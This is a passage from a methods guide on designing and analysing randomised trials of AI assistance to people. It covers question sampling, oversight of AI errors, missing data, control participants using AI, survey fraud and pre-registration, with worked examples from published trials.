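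Sometimes that claim is enough. If the tasks are an entire licensing exam, or the specific steps of a laboratory procedure that a government is worried about, there is no wider set of questions to generalise to. A trial may also need to show only that an AI can change people's performance on some task. The claim is not enough when a paper tests 20 questions about contract law and concludes that the AI helps people with contract law in general.

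Random effects for questions don't guarantee that such a conclusion is sound either. They treat the questions as a random sample from a larger set, but researchers usually write or select them by hand, so the results extend at most to other questions that the same process might have produced. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore argues that a replication should sample new items as well as new people, and often more items than the original study had.

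### Questions the AI gets wrong

The number of questions matters most in trials of oversight, which test whether people notice an AI's mistakes. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with 106 freelancers, GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. If everyone finished, participants gave 106 × 12 = 1,272 responses to those 12 questions, but any conclusion about catching errors still depends on 12 mistakes by one model.

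Two of the findings rest on these questions: participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them online, and the research guidance did not significantly change how often they ended up correct. Suppose the effect of guidance on catching errors varies between mistakes with a standard deviation of 20 points. Twelve mistakes then give a standard error of at least 20 / √12 ≈ 5.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points, however many people take part.

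Recchia and colleagues' mixed model suggests that questions differ more than people. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants. Part of the variation between questions must come from whether GPT-4 was right. These figures describe variation in the general level of people's answers, which mostly cancels when two arms answer the same questions. It matters directly for a claim about a single arm, such as "people catch 40% of the AI's errors".

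In their earlier Prolific experiment, each of the 192 participants answered four questions from a pool of 192, and the model had been wrong on exactly one of the four. This gave only 192 responses to mistakes, but they covered many more than 12 different mistakes. Participants ended up correct in 72 of these cases. Those who had read arguments for both answers did better than the rest (p < 0.001), though this analysis was exploratory. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so the participant did not have to catch an error.

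Researchers can include more AI mistakes by choosing questions that the AI gets wrong, but this changes the average effect. Suppose access to an AI raises participants' accuracy by 15 percentage points on questions the AI gets right and lowers it by 25 on questions it gets wrong. If *w* is the share of questions the AI gets wrong, the average effect is 15 × (1 − *w*) − 25 × *w* percentage points.

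| Share of questions the AI gets wrong | Average effect of the AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | +11 points |
| 25% | +5 points |
| 37.5% | 0 |
| 50% | −5 points |

The same AI and the same people can thus produce a benefit, no effect or harm, depending on how many questions with wrong AI answers the researchers put in the quiz. The average effect in such a trial means little unless the share of wrong answers matches the AI's error rate in the setting of interest.

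Analysts can estimate the effects of right and wrong AI answers separately, then weight them by a realistic error rate, such as 10%. A trial with 24 right and 24 wrong answers estimates the effect of wrong answers more precisely than one with 36 right and 12 wrong. The weighted average is accurate only if people respond to each answer the same way whatever the error rate. If participants notice that half of the answers are wrong, they will probably trust the AI less, so they may catch more errors and reject more good advice than ordinary users would. Giving each participant a different sample of mistakes avoids this problem, because each person sees only a few while the trial as a whole covers many.

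### Six sepsis cases and 228 physicians

Sivaraman and colleagues published a trial in October 2026 that accounted for both participants and questions. They studied treatment decisions for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors treating it must choose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. An existing AI system used the records of similar patients to estimate the risk of death under each option.

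The researchers randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Each physician decided on four cases drawn at random from six, and could then do the other two. One randomly selected case came without advice. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating for that case.

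| Advice | Optimal decisions | Odds ratio against no advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 1.69 | 1.10 to 2.58 |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 1.08 | 0.72 to 1.63 |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 0.81 | 0.54 to 1.22 |

These odds ratios come from a mixed logistic model with random effects for respondent and case. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment did better than those who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 1.39 to 3.12, p = 0.002). None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice. The p-value for the recommended treatment against no advice was 0.077, although the confidence interval in the table excludes 1. This is apparently because the researchers corrected the p-values for multiple comparisons but not the intervals.

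The pre-registered analysis used the experts' full seven-point ratings instead of dividing them into optimal and not optimal. Sivaraman and colleagues moved this analysis to the supplement because it is harder to interpret. It gave an odds ratio of 1.46 (1.10 to 1.95) between recommended treatment and options to avoid, with a p-value of 0.049. The effect was in the same direction as the headline result, but the evidence was much weaker than that result suggests.

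The random effect for case allows some cases to be harder than others. The published description includes no random slope, so the model appears to give the kind of advice the same effect in every case. A constant effect is doubtful because the quality of the advice varied. A participant who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen the optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time, or in about two of the six cases.

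The gap between recommended treatment and options to avoid was 13.4 points, and the published interval implies a standard error of about 3.8 points. If the gap varied across cases with a standard deviation of 12 points, having only six cases would contribute a standard error of 12 / √6 ≈ 4.9 points, bringing the combined standard error to √(3.8² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.2 points. With so few cases, the p-value would then be roughly 0.05, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The result is fairly good evidence about these six patients but much weaker evidence about complex sepsis in general.

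The small number of cases matters even more for the paper's explanation of the result. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment next to it on a grid of fluid and drug options, and these neighbouring choices were far more likely to be optimal than those further away (odds ratio 48.4). Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted weak advice into better plans. But with poor recommendations in only about four cases, this finding depends heavily on whether the best treatment happened to lie next to the AI's in those four. A larger set of cases could settle this without taking more of each physician's time, although experts would have to rate every option. In the existing set, the panel discussed 28 of the 88 treatments because its members' ratings differed widely.

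### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas become awkward when participants answer different numbers of questions, each arm has its own correlation, or the analysis is a logistic mixed model. Simulation handles all of these. The researcher simulates many trials from an invented population with a known effect and runs the planned analysis on each. The share of significant results is the estimated power. DeBruine and Barr's tutorial shows how to simulate such data in R, with both participants and items as random factors.

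This pseudocode simulates a trial with separate arms and shared questions. It works in log-odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

```
repeat 2,000 times:
    for each participant:
        ability = random normal, mean 0, SD 0.7
    for each question:
        difficulty = random normal, mean 0, SD 0.85
        benefit = random normal, mean 0.25, SD 0.8
    assign half of the participants to the AI at random
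    for each participant and each question:
        log_odds = 0.5 + ability - difficulty
        if the participant has the AI: add benefit
        correct = 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-log_odds)), else 0
    run the planned analysis and store its p-value
power = share of stored p-values below 0.05
```

With these values, participants average roughly 60% without the AI and 65% with it, and the intraclass correlation is close to 0.10. The variation in benefit between questions, set here at 0.8, is usually the least certain input because few trials report it. Researchers should try several values for it, including zero, and see how much the result changes.

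The simulation should include everything the real trial will, such as dropping inattentive participants or simplifying a model that fails to converge. Recchia and colleagues planned complex mixed models for their Prolific experiment, but some failed to converge or gave singular fits. Simulating the experiment with its four questions per person would probably have revealed this in advance.

Researchers should also run the simulation with a mean benefit of zero, keeping the variation between questions. About 5% of the p-values should fall below 0.05. With 213 people per arm and 20 questions, the share will be nearer 50% if the analysis clusters only by participant. When the mean benefit is 5 points, the same analysis would appear to have power of about 66%, whereas a correct test of the benefit across questions in general would have about 17%. With 2,000 repetitions, the simulation's standard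 error is about 1 percentage point, which is small enough to tell these figures apart.

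## Dropouts, unfinished tasks and control participants who use AI

In real trials, unlike simulated ones, participants quit halfway, leave hard tasks unfinished and, in the control arm, use AI tools they agreed not to use. Like carryover, these problems shift the estimate itself, so a correct standard error doesn't fix them.

### When missing answers do no harm

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values are missing, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Responses are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one doesn't depend on the participant or the answer, as when a server fault deletes 5% of records. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the researchers recorded, such as the arm, a pre-test score or earlier answers. Neither condition holds if people skip the questions they expect to get wrong and nothing the researchers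 recorded predicts which ones.

Ordinary GEE gives valid estimates when responses are missing completely at random, or when the chance of a missing response depends only on predictors, such as the arm, that are in a correct model. It is generally biased if people leave for reasons linked to their ability and the model omits ability, even if the researchers measured it.

In the earlier population, half the people are strong and average 80%, and half are weak and average 40%. Suppose an AI makes the quiz less tedious but doesn't change anyone's accuracy. Half of the weak participants in the control arm quit before the last ten questions, while everyone in the assisted arm stays. On those questions the control arm averages (80 + 0.5 × 40) / 1.5 ≈ 67% and the assisted arm averages 60%, so the AI appears to lower accuracy by 7 points.

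### Weights, imputation and bounds

Weighted GEE weights each response by the inverse of its estimated chance of being observed. If a pre-test shows who is weak, each weak participant who stayed gets a weight of 2 and so also represents one who left. The control average becomes (80 + 0.5 × 2 × 40) / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 60%, the correct value. This works if the responses are missing at random and the analyst's model of who leaves is right. The weights can be unstable, because someone with a 2% chance of staying gets a weight of 50.

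In multiple imputation, the analyst fills each gap several times with random draws from a model of the recorded data, then analyses every completed data set. The model must include differences between participants, or the filled-in answers will be too independent. The estimate is the average over the *M* data sets, and its variance is

average variance within data sets + (1 + 1/*M*) × variance between their estimates.

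If five imputed data sets each give a standard error of 3.7 points, and the variance between their estimates is 2, the pooled standard error is √(13.7 + 1.2 × 2) ≈ 4.0 points. Mixed models fitted by maximum likelihood can also handle responses that are missing at random, if their other assumptions hold.

Researchers can put bounds on the gain without assuming anything about why people left. Suppose 10% of each arm in the 100-person trial leave before answering anything, and the rest average 60% correct without the AI and 65% with it. The control average would be 54% if all the missing answers were wrong and 64% if all were right. The assisted arm's average would be between 58.5% and 68.5%, so the gain lies between −5.5 and +14.5 points, before allowing for chance. This range is 20 points wide, which is the sum of the percentages missing from the two arms.

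Worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful when many people drop out. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,795 adults in Argentina to answer a boss's email about a business problem with or without an AI assistant. Only 64% of the assisted arm and 66% of the control arm finished. On the trial's 10-point scale, worst-case bounds on the assistant's effect would be 7 points wide.

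The analyst can get much narrower bounds by assuming that the AI can change completion in only one direction, a method that economists associate with David Lee. Here the control arm has slightly more finishers, so the analyst removes 2/66 of them, or about 3%, and estimates the effect twice, once without the best performers and once without the worst. The two estimates bound the effect among people who would have finished in either arm. Losing a third of the participants therefore matters less for that group than it first appears, but the trial provides little information about those who left.

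### The Figma trial

Missing times are harder to handle than missing answers. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, researchers at the software company Figma tested their own tool, Figma Make, which turns written prompts into designs. They recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers and gave half of each group the tool. Everyone attempted three tasks in the same order: converting a social media post to dark mode, adding an item to a menu, and building a comment panel that opens with a click. A moderator stopped the clock when the design matched a reference image.

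In the GEE analysis of log minutes, people who completed the tasks took about 20% less time with the tool, with the three tasks weighted equally. But the tool raised the chance of completing the third task by 19.9 percentage points (standard error 6.8), so the finishers in the two arms were not comparable.

The published rates imply that about 31 people finished the third task without the tool and 42 with it. Product managers, who were slower on average, made up nine of the 31 and 19 of the 42. The researchers adjusted for job role, but the same problem exists within each role. The nine of 25 unassisted product managers who finished were probably among the most capable. The 19 assisted product managers who finished probably included about ten who would not have finished without the tool.

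The reported saving of 15 minutes for product managers on this task therefore compares different kinds of people. The true saving for those who would have finished anyway could be larger or smaller. Figma's researchers acknowledge this and advise reading the times alongside the completion rates. Among designers, completion of the third task differed by only 1.6 points, which makes their saving of 7 minutes 41 seconds (standard error 2:47) more trustworthy. The best evidence that the tool helped product managers is the 38-point rise in their completion rate, which covers everyone assigned.

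### How finishers' times can mislead

The table shows two hypothetical AI tools. Half the people in each arm are skilled, and everyone has a 60-minute limit.

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Average of finishers | Average with unfinished tasks counted as 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A: without | 20 min | unfinished | 20 min | 40 min |
| Tool A: with | 15 min | 25 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Tool B: without | 20 min | 40 min | 30 min | 30 min |
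| Tool B: with | 20 min | unfinished | 20 min | 40 min |

Tool A saves skilled people five minutes, but it also lets unskilled people finish, so comparing only the finishers' times shows no benefit. Tool B appears to save ten minutes in the same comparison because it makes unskilled people give up, even though it speeds nobody up.

Lee's method gives valid but wide bounds for tool A. Half of the assisted finishers would have finished without it. The tool saved them five minutes if they were the faster half, but slowed them by five minutes if they were the slower half. Imputation doesn't suit this problem, because someone who would never have finished has no completion time to estimate.

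It is better to choose an outcome that exists for everyone:

- whether the participant finished within the limit
- minutes taken, with unfinished tasks counted as the full limit, as in the last column
- the median time, with unfinished tasks ranked as slower than all finished ones
- the quality of whatever the participant has produced when time runs out.

Counting an unfinished task as 60 minutes makes the average depend on that limit, so researchers should choose the limit beforehand and also report the completion rate. The median doesn't require assigning a time to unfinished tasks, but it is undefined when fewer than half of the participants finish, as happened with Figma's unassisted product managers on the third task.

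### Keeping people in the arm they were assigned to

The trial of 101 physicians used an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares participants by the group they were originally assigned to. This estimates the effect of offering the AI and preserves the balance that randomisation created.

That effect shrinks if control participants use AI. Suppose using an AI raises accuracy by 10 points, and that 90% of the assisted arm and 30% of the control arm use one. The expected gap between the arms is 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6 points. Detecting 6 points instead of 10 takes about (10/6)² ≈ 2.8 times as many participants.

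In the Argentine trial, the researchers told everyone to stay on the page and saved each draft answer every minute. About 31% of controls left the page during the task. About 6% of controls left direct traces of AI, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation, and another 7% left the page and added text in sudden large blocks. Together, these groups give an estimate of 13% for AI use among controls, which misses anyone who used AI on a phone without leaving the page.

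Cruces and colleagues analysed participants by their original assignment. Among less educated participants, access to the AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations. In this group, 81% of those given access used the assistant, while an estimated 11% of controls used AI. Dividing 1.24 by the difference in usage, 0.70, gives about 1.8 standard deviations. This is the complier-average causal effect, the effect of using AI on people who use it only if assigned to it. The calculation assumes that assignment affects scores only through AI use and that nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned.

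*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends analysing participants by original assignment in the main analysis and estimating the complier effect as a check. It suggests defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned AI on more than 80% of tasks. If lighter use also helps, a high threshold exaggerates the complier effect, because the calculation divides by only the share of people above the threshold.

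Cruces and colleagues call their estimates conservative because some control participants used AI, which shrinks the measured effect. That is reassuring in a study of productivity, but in a trial of biological risk it makes a model look safer than it is. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run such trials. Interviewees said that control participants can use commercial chatbots after hours and that search engines now include AI. The advice from these interviews includes giving participants monitored devices and reporting any breaches.

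### Moved participants and failed solutions

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) asked whether code written with AI is harder for the next developer to change. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application. Those who preferred to use AI did so, and a random selection of the others worked without it. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new developer one of these solutions to extend without AI.

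Of the 38 people in the no-AI group who submitted valid first-phase solutions, one reported using AI. The researchers moved that solution to the AI group, which grew from 38 to 39 while the no-AI group fell to 37. This did little harm, because participants' preferences had largely determined the groups and the researchers treat the phase as observational. Moving one person also can't explain a median time that was 30.7% shorter with AI.

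Moving participants between arms can create an apparent effect. Suppose each arm has 30 people who need 40 minutes and ten who need 60, and the AI doesn't change these times. Five of the slow controls get stuck and try an AI anyway.

| What the analyst does with the five | Without the AI | With the AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them in the control arm | 45.0 min | 45.0 min | none |
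| Excludes them | 42.9 min | 45.0 min | 2.1 min slower |
| Moves them to the AI arm | 42.9 min | 46.7 min | 3.8 min slower |

Borg and colleagues also excluded solutions that failed automated tests. In the randomised phase, only 75 of the 225 assigned developers submitted one that passed. Their median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster with the AI code to 38 minutes slower. If confusing code made weaker developers give up, those who remained would be faster, and the code would look easier to extend than it was.

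An analysis by original assignment would compare the share of each group that produced working code within a set time. It could safely leave out people who withdrew before seeing any code, since the code can't have influenced them.

The logged times were also unreliable because almost half of all participants took breaks. The researchers largely replaced those people's logged times with their own estimates, and dropped 11 values above 16 hours. A single timed session would have avoided this problem.

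### Who is answering

Sometimes the person who does the task is not the person recruited. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell worker accounts for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. This trade undermines any claim about the population studied. It also means that an analyst who clusters by account will treat one person with ten accounts as ten independent participants.

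For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and tested several checks and deterrents against AI use. They suspected AI-written answers from 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. On MTurk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. Each figure comes from about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI.

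| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recording copied questions and pasted answers | With self-reports, flagged every response that manual review suspected |
| Asking whether people used AI | Nobody on Prolific said yes; 39% on MTurk did |
| Counting switches to other tabs | Many false alarms and many misses |
| Looking for fast completion | Suspected AI users were no faster (median 10 minutes, against 6 for others) |
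| Blocking copy and paste (MTurk) | At least 27% may still have used AI, and 29% of responses were poor |
| Asking people not to use AI (Prolific) | Suspected use fell from 8% to 0%, which could be chance |

AI agents that complete a whole survey are harder to catch. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that an agent built by Westwood (2025) in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* passed about 99.8% of standard attention checks. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors recognised fully AI-written answers but did little better than chance on agent-completed surveys. Combining clues from all of a respondent's answers raised the detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

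Researchers disagree about how common such agents are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat and confuses separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found they were not yet doing so. Prolific employees co-wrote both that study and the Rothschild paper, which is a reason for caution. Westwood's experiment shows that an agent can pass the checks, but it didn't measure how many participants use one. For a trial of AI assistance, the 13% of controls in Argentina is more relevant than any opinion survey, because those participants were also paid for good work. That figure dates from late 2025, so researchers should measure AI use in their own trial.

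Researchers should not exclude participants just because a weak check flags them for AI use. Suppose 8% of participants use AI, and a check catches 75% of them but also flags 25% of everyone else. Only 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.23) ≈ 21% of the people it flags have used AI. A further problem in a trial is that AI use breaks the rules only in the control arm, so excluding suspected users removes people from that arm alone.

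Researchers can avoid this by screening for bots, duplicate accounts and inattention before they assign anyone to an arm. Screening can be quick. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 Prolific respondents passed a visual test in about 11 seconds on average, though this result doesn't show how many AI agents the test would stop. After assignment, suspected AI users should stay in the main analysis, and any secondary analysis that excludes them should follow rules written into the plan.

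### What to log and how to pay

The most useful record is a list of everyone assigned, with their arm, when they left and which tasks they had finished. Researchers need it to calculate completion rates and bounds. The software should also record start and finish times, idle time, messages to the AI, pasted text and when participants leave the page. Saving drafts every minute, as in the Argentine trial, preserves text that participants later disguise. Both arms need the same logging and, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends, the same interface, with the AI switched off for controls. Researchers should tell participants about the logging, as Xu and Malkin did.

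Moderated sessions like Figma's make it harder for participants to use forbidden tools, but they cost more. Researchers can also ask participants at the end whether they used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. This costs almost nothing, though few may admit to using it.

If control participants barely try, the AI will appear to help more than it would help motivated people. Bonuses can encourage effort, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that they can also tempt people to break the rules. In Argentina, the top bonus for about 20 minutes of work was worth more than 15 hours at the minimum wage, which probably encouraged both effort and forbidden AI use.

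Cruces and colleagues awarded bonuses by ranking participants only against others in the same arm and education group, so controls didn't have to compete with people who had an AI. A payment per answer would reward rushing, and a bonus for speed would reward handing the whole task to a chatbot. A reasonable scheme pays a fixed amount for the full session, whether or not the participant solves the task, plus a modest bonus for quality, calculated within each arm.

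## Fixing the analysis in advance by pre-registration

Researchers who handle clustering, small samples and dropouts correctly can still reach a false conclusion if they try several sound analyses and report the one they like best. Suppose the AI has no effect in the 100-person trial and the researchers calculate every standard error by participant. A test of one outcome then gives a false positive 5% of the time.

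But they record three outcomes: accuracy, speed and confidence. If these are unrelated, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. They also check the results after 50 participants, stop if anything is significant, and otherwise continue to 100. For a single outcome, the extra check raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8.3%. (It doesn't double, because the first 50 people count in both tests.) With three outcomes and two checks, the rate is

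1 − (1 − 0.083)³ ≈ 23%.

That figure is nearly as high as the 25% that comes from ignoring the clustering in the same trial. It would be lower if the outcomes were correlated, but researchers' decisions about whom to exclude, which predictors to add and which subgroups to examine can each raise it.

Choosing analyses by their p-values is called p-hacking. Researchers can do it in good faith, because once they have seen the data, they can usually think of a good reason for an exclusion that makes the result significant. Pre-registration makes them commit to their analysis choices before they know which ones would produce a significant result.

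### A plan for the 100-person trial

A useful plan is specific enough that two analysts who had never met would get the same number from the same data.

| Item | Text of the plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Access to the AI changes the percentage of questions answered correctly. Two-sided test at the 5% level. |
| Estimand | Difference in mean percentage correct between having the AI on all 20 questions and having it on none, among US adults on Prolific, for these 20 questions, with every participant counting equally. |
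| Primary outcome | Share of the 20 questions that a participant answers correctly within the session. Unanswered questions count as wrong. |
| Sample size | 100 participants, 50 per arm. With an intraclass correlation of 0.10, this gives 80% power for a gain of about 10 points. |
| Cluster variable | `participant`, with a number unique across the whole trial. |
| Model | GEE of `correct ~ ai`, with identity link, constant variance, working independence and no other predictors. |
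| Small-sample correction | CR2 standard error with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom. Permutation test on participants as a check. |
| Exclusions | Screen for inattention and duplicate accounts before assignment. After assignment, exclude only people who withdraw consent. |
| Stopping rule | Stop recruiting when 100 people have an arm. Nobody compares the arms before data collection ends. |
| Other outcomes | Minutes per question, confidence when right, confidence when wrong. Holm's correction across these three. Label everything else exploratory. |
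| Fallback | If the software returns no estimate or no standard error, use Welch's *t*-test on participants' percentages. |
| AI version | Exact version name, system prompt, settings and tools. If the provider withdraws the version, stop recruiting and analyse everyone assigned so far. |

Researchers can easily leave the cluster variable out of the plan. If they write only that they will "compare accuracy between the arms with a regression", they can report either the naive analysis (p = 0.02) or the correct one (p = 0.17) and still follow the plan.

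When the researchers state the sample size in the pre-registration, they also have to acknowledge that 100 people are too few to detect a 5-point gain reliably. They may then recruit more while they still can.

Unanswered questions count as wrong, so every participant has 20 scored responses and the analyst doesn't need to choose a missing-data method later. But an AI that only makes people more likely to finish will also raise scores, so the researchers should report completion rates alongside them.

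Even a registered exclusion rule can cause bias. In their 192-person experiment, Recchia and colleagues followed a registered rule to replace anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question. Half of the participants had extra arguments to read, so a careless person in that group may have been less likely to fall below that limit. Rules based on behaviour before assignment avoid this problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends reporting the number of exclusions, the reasons for them, and the results with and without them.

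Some teams will want to check the results early, for example to save money if the effect is large. They can plan one check at the halfway point and use a p-value threshold of about 0.029 for both that test and the final one, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For checks on data quality, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends setting numerical limits in advance, such as a dropout rate at which recruitment pauses, and keeping a dated log of every decision.

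A pre-registration should specify the exact version of the AI, because companies change the model behind a product name such as "ChatGPT". Recchia and colleagues named dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613. Even a fixed version can give different people different answers to the same question, so in their 106-person experiment they generated the AI's answers beforehand and showed everyone the same ones.

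The best plan includes the analysis script, tested on simulated data. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. Testing the script on simulated data would catch many of the mistakes that affect GEE, such as participant numbers that restart in each arm.

### Handling several outcomes

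If researchers name one primary outcome, its test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many other outcomes they measure. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming one, and allows it to be a composite if the researchers justify and register the weights.

The secondary outcomes still need a correction, and Holm's method is a simple one. With three outcomes, the analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017, the next with 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that is above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041, only the first outcome is significant. The second is not because 0.030 is above 0.025, so the third is not either, even though 0.041 is below 0.05. This method keeps the chance of any false positive among the three at or below 5%, whether or not the outcomes are correlated.

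Researchers can still analyse anything else they find interesting, as long as they label those analyses exploratory so that readers know the researchers chose them after seeing the data.

### Registries and registered reports

*Principles and Guidelines* lists four places to register a trial:

- the Open Science Framework (OSF), a general research repository
- AsPredicted, where researchers answer a short set of questions
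- ClinicalTrials.gov, mainly for medical trials
- the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials.

All of these registries record the date of registration, but none guarantees a good plan. The economists' registry requires only an outline, and about half of the researchers who use it attach an analysis plan (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*). In psychology, "pre-registration" normally implies a plan, so the word can mean very different things in two papers.

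A registered report goes further by having a journal review the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers think the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal promises to publish it whatever the result. Once the plan is accepted, the researchers can make only minor changes to it, with the editor's approval, but they may add exploratory analyses. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and counts more than 300 journals that now offer it.

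The promise to publish removes much of the incentive to find a significant result, which ordinary pre-registration leaves in place. Reviewers can also spot a missing cluster variable while there is still time to fix it. The main drawback for AI trials is delay, since a model may be out of date by the time the reviewers approve the plan. Researchers could reduce this problem by registering a rule for choosing the model, such as using the newest one a named company offers on the day recruitment opens.

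### When a registered model fails

In the 192-person experiment, Recchia and colleagues pre-registered mixed models that turned out to be too complex for the data. Each participant answered only four questions, once before and once after talking to the AI, and each question went to only four people on average. The models had random effects for participants and questions, plus predictors such as numeracy, a reasoning test and the topic. The accuracy model failed to converge, and the model for the probability that participants assigned to the right answer produced a singular fit.

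Recchia and colleagues reported both outcomes and added simplified models without the extra predictors or the random effects. These models treat a participant's answers as independent of one another. This made little difference for the probabilities. The test of whether reading arguments for both answers helped gave p = 0.35 in the full model and 0.38 in the simplified one. This often happens with singular fits, because dropping a random effect whose estimated variance is zero changes almost nothing.

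For accuracy, only the simplified model gave a result, so the fallback matters more. Accuracy rose from 56% to 69% among people who did not see the arguments. Among those who did, it rose to 73% from about 53%, a starting point that follows from the overall average of 55%. Their gain was therefore about 7 points larger. The published coefficient for this comparison is −0.12, with p = 0.43, but it seems to be the wrong coefficient. It matches the gap between the groups before they had used the AI:

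log(0.53 / 0.47) − log(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ −0.12.

If all answers were independent, the 7-point difference in gains would have a standard error of about 4.9 points and a p-value of about 0.16. But a participant's first and final answers to the same question are surely correlated, which lowers the standard error because whatever they share cancels out of the gain. The standard error would be about 4.1 points and the p-value 0.10 with a correlation of 0.3, or about 3.4 points and 0.05 with a correlation of 0.5. If some people gain more than others from talking to the AI, that would increase the standard error.

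Leaving out the participants may therefore have hidden a benefit of the arguments, but the evidence for that benefit is still weak. Part of the larger gain comes from a lower starting point, which was probably due to chance, and final accuracy differed by only 4 points, with a standard error of about 3.3.

A registered fallback could have kept the clustering at every step:

1. Fit the full model, including a random slope for time. If the fit is singular, report it and keep the result.
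2. If the model doesn't converge, try a second search algorithm.
3. If it still fails, remove numeracy, the reasoning test and the topic, then the random effect for questions. Never remove the participants.
4. If that fails too, calculate each participant's gain and compare the groups with a *t*-test.

The last step always gives an answer, provided the gains vary:

```r
g <- aggregate(cbind(first, final) ~ participant + arguments,
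               data = d, FUN = mean)
g$gain <- g$final - g$first
t.test(gain ~ arguments, data = g)
```

Here `first` and `final` are 1 if the participant's answer was right at that time and 0 if not. The plan should also define when a model has failed, for example when both search algorithms give a convergence warning. Otherwise the analyst can decide that a model has failed because its p-value is disappointing.

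The same registration contained a logical error. It nested participants within the two groups as a random effect, when the models already compared those groups as a fixed effect. Recchia and colleagues corrected this, disclosed the correction in an appendix, and reported that it did not meaningfully change any result. Analysts who find an error in a registered plan should fix it openly instead of following the plan.

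Their 106-person experiment had a much simpler plan. It reduced the eight hypotheses to three, and its primary analyses were *t*-tests on participants' averages, which can't fail to converge. The registration also specified when to switch to simpler versions of the secondary mixed model.

### What the first wave alone would have shown

For their 106-person experiment on AI-written research guidance, Recchia and colleagues registered a plan to recruit 70 people in a first wave and 36 in a second. Some people dropped out of the first wave, so the final numbers were 67 and 39. The table gives the p-values from the published version.

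| Outcome | Wave 1 (67 people) | Wave 2 (39 people) | Both waves (106 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.027 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Final log-odds given to the right answer | 0.029 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Improvement in those log-odds | 0.018 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

In the first wave, the people who received guidance did worse on all three outcomes. A team without a registered sample size could have stopped there and published three significant findings that AI guidance harms human oversight. The registered primary analysis used both waves and found no significant difference. (The registered secondary mixed model did give p = 0.010 for the improvement, but probably only because it left out a random slope.)

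The three small p-values from the first wave are weaker evidence than they appear. All three outcomes are calculated from the same final probabilities, so they largely repeat one another. Holm's correction would leave none of them significant, because the smallest p-value, 0.018, is above the threshold of 0.017. Testing each wave separately as well as both together raises the false-positive rate for a single outcome from 5% to about 11%.

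Recchia and colleagues changed the trial between waves, so the guidance might have been harmful only in the first. In the second wave they offered $15 for each correct answer and explicitly allowed people to spend more than 20 minutes on a question. They suggest that these changes may have encouraged more thorough research in both groups. But the change in p-value from 0.018 to 0.87 does not show that the guidance's effect differed between waves. Its effect on the improvement in log-odds was −0.27 in the first wave and +0.02 in the second. The difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.20, which gives a p-value of about 0.15.

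Recchia and colleagues labelled the analyses by wave as exploratory and disclosed that the new payments departed from the registration, so readers can judge how much weight to give the first wave.

### Whether pre-registration works

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which was pre-registered, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which were pre-registered, only two (8%) did.

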